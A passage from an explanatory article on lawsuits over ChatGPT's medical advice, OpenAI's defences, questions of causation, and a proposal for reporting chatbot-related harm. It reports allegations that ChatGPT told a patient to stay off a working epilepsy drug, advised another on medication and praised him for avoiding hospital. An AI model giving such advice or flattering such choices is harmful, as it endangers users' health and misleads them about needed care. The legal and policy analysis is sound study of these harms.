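Section 2052 may be more promising for them. California exempts some unlicensed health practitioners from it, but not those who recommend stopping drugs prescribed by a licensed practitioner. Winters's lawyers cite this condition, though their wording mistakenly implies that OpenAI met it. The condition fits Wan's case much better than Winters's, because ChatGPT told Wan to stay at zero but mostly advised Winters on what to take.

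### The defences, and the problem of causation

OpenAI told The New York Times that its terms of service bar using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. It gave The Jerusalem Post a similar answer about the bromide case, adding that it had trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance.

The terms would carry more weight if the company had discouraged such use in practice. Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT as a way for people to manage their healthcare without mentioning that it could be wrong. The National Law Review says that a disclaimer may matter but doesn't settle every question about design, warnings or foreseeable risks. The improvement in newer models is mainly relevant to what OpenAI should have to change now. It doesn't show whether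 GPT-4o was safe enough when these people used it, and it may even suggest that a safer design was possible.

Causation is probably a better defence, as the Winters suit shows. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to stay in his recliner for weeks and reassured him about his symptoms. On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the arteries of the lungs), which his doctors concluded was caused by moving so little. But according to the complaint, he was also too dizzy to move around much, and smaller clots may have caused his earlier symptoms. If they did, the illness began before much of the advice, and the main harm was a delayed diagnosis.

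Emergency staff had also examined him on 8 June and found him stable, which supports OpenAI. But members of his church urged him to go to hospital, and ChatGPT allegedly praised him for choosing to recover at home. The drug advice doesn't appear to have caused the embolism, and it matters to the suit mainly as evidence that ChatGPT was acting as a doctor.

The dispute in Wan's case will probably be over how much the taper raised her risk of dying. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which here would mean that the taper more than doubled her risk. That is plausible for someone who stops an epilepsy drug that was working, but nobody has measured the increase for a patient like her. ChatGPT need not have been the only cause for the claim to succeed, since a death can have several substantial causes.

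States can partly avoid this problem by suing over what OpenAI told the public, since they then generally have less need to prove that a particular reply injured a particular person. Florida sued on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October, and Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* lists dangerous medical advice among their allegations. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the eight states want civil penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works, and that none of the allegations has been established in court. The suits are mainly about children, self-harm and violence, so a victory might do little to prevent adults from stopping their medicines.

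### A place to report harm

A lawsuit usually begins after a serious injury and concerns one person. DeVerna and colleagues propose a system that could find patterns earlier, modelled on the reporting of side effects from drugs. (CBS News attributes their paper, published in Nature Health, to Binghamton University, though only one of the four works there.)

The paper proposes giving users a legal right to access their own health conversations with a chatbot, so that patients can show a doctor what they read. It also calls for reports of harm to be collected and investigated, and for companies to disclose how their models handle health questions and which exchanges they flag internally. Independent researchers would also need access to the systems, because companies have little reason to report their own failures. The paper concedes that this would expose sensitive data to more people, and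 warns that large platforms in the European Union have fallen well short of similar access rules.

Like the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, such reports can't give a rate of harm, but they can point to a model that needs investigating. Drug regulators often compare proportions. If 30 of 200 reports about one model concerned stopping a medicine, compared with 40 of 800 reports about all other models, the ratio would be:

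(30 ÷ 200) ÷ (40 ÷ 800) = 15% ÷ 5% = 3

That would justify a closer look, although a widely read news story about the model could produce the same ratio. A report would be most useful if it included the exact messages, the model version, the drug and the date of each dose change. With the bromide patient's permission, his doctors could have read what ChatGPT told him instead of trying to reproduce it.

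The system would miss people who never connect an injury with a chatbot's advice. DeVerna and colleagues note that a user who wrongly believes his symptoms are harmless may not link a late diagnosis to the conversation that reassured him. Doctors could find some of these cases by asking patients who have stopped a drug where they got the idea.

Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* reports that the researchers also want policymakers to consider extending doctors' malpractice liability to companies whose chatbots give medical guidance. A court would then compare the advice with what a competent doctor would have given. Wan's neurologist has said that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice. Her parents would still have to prove that the advice caused her death.
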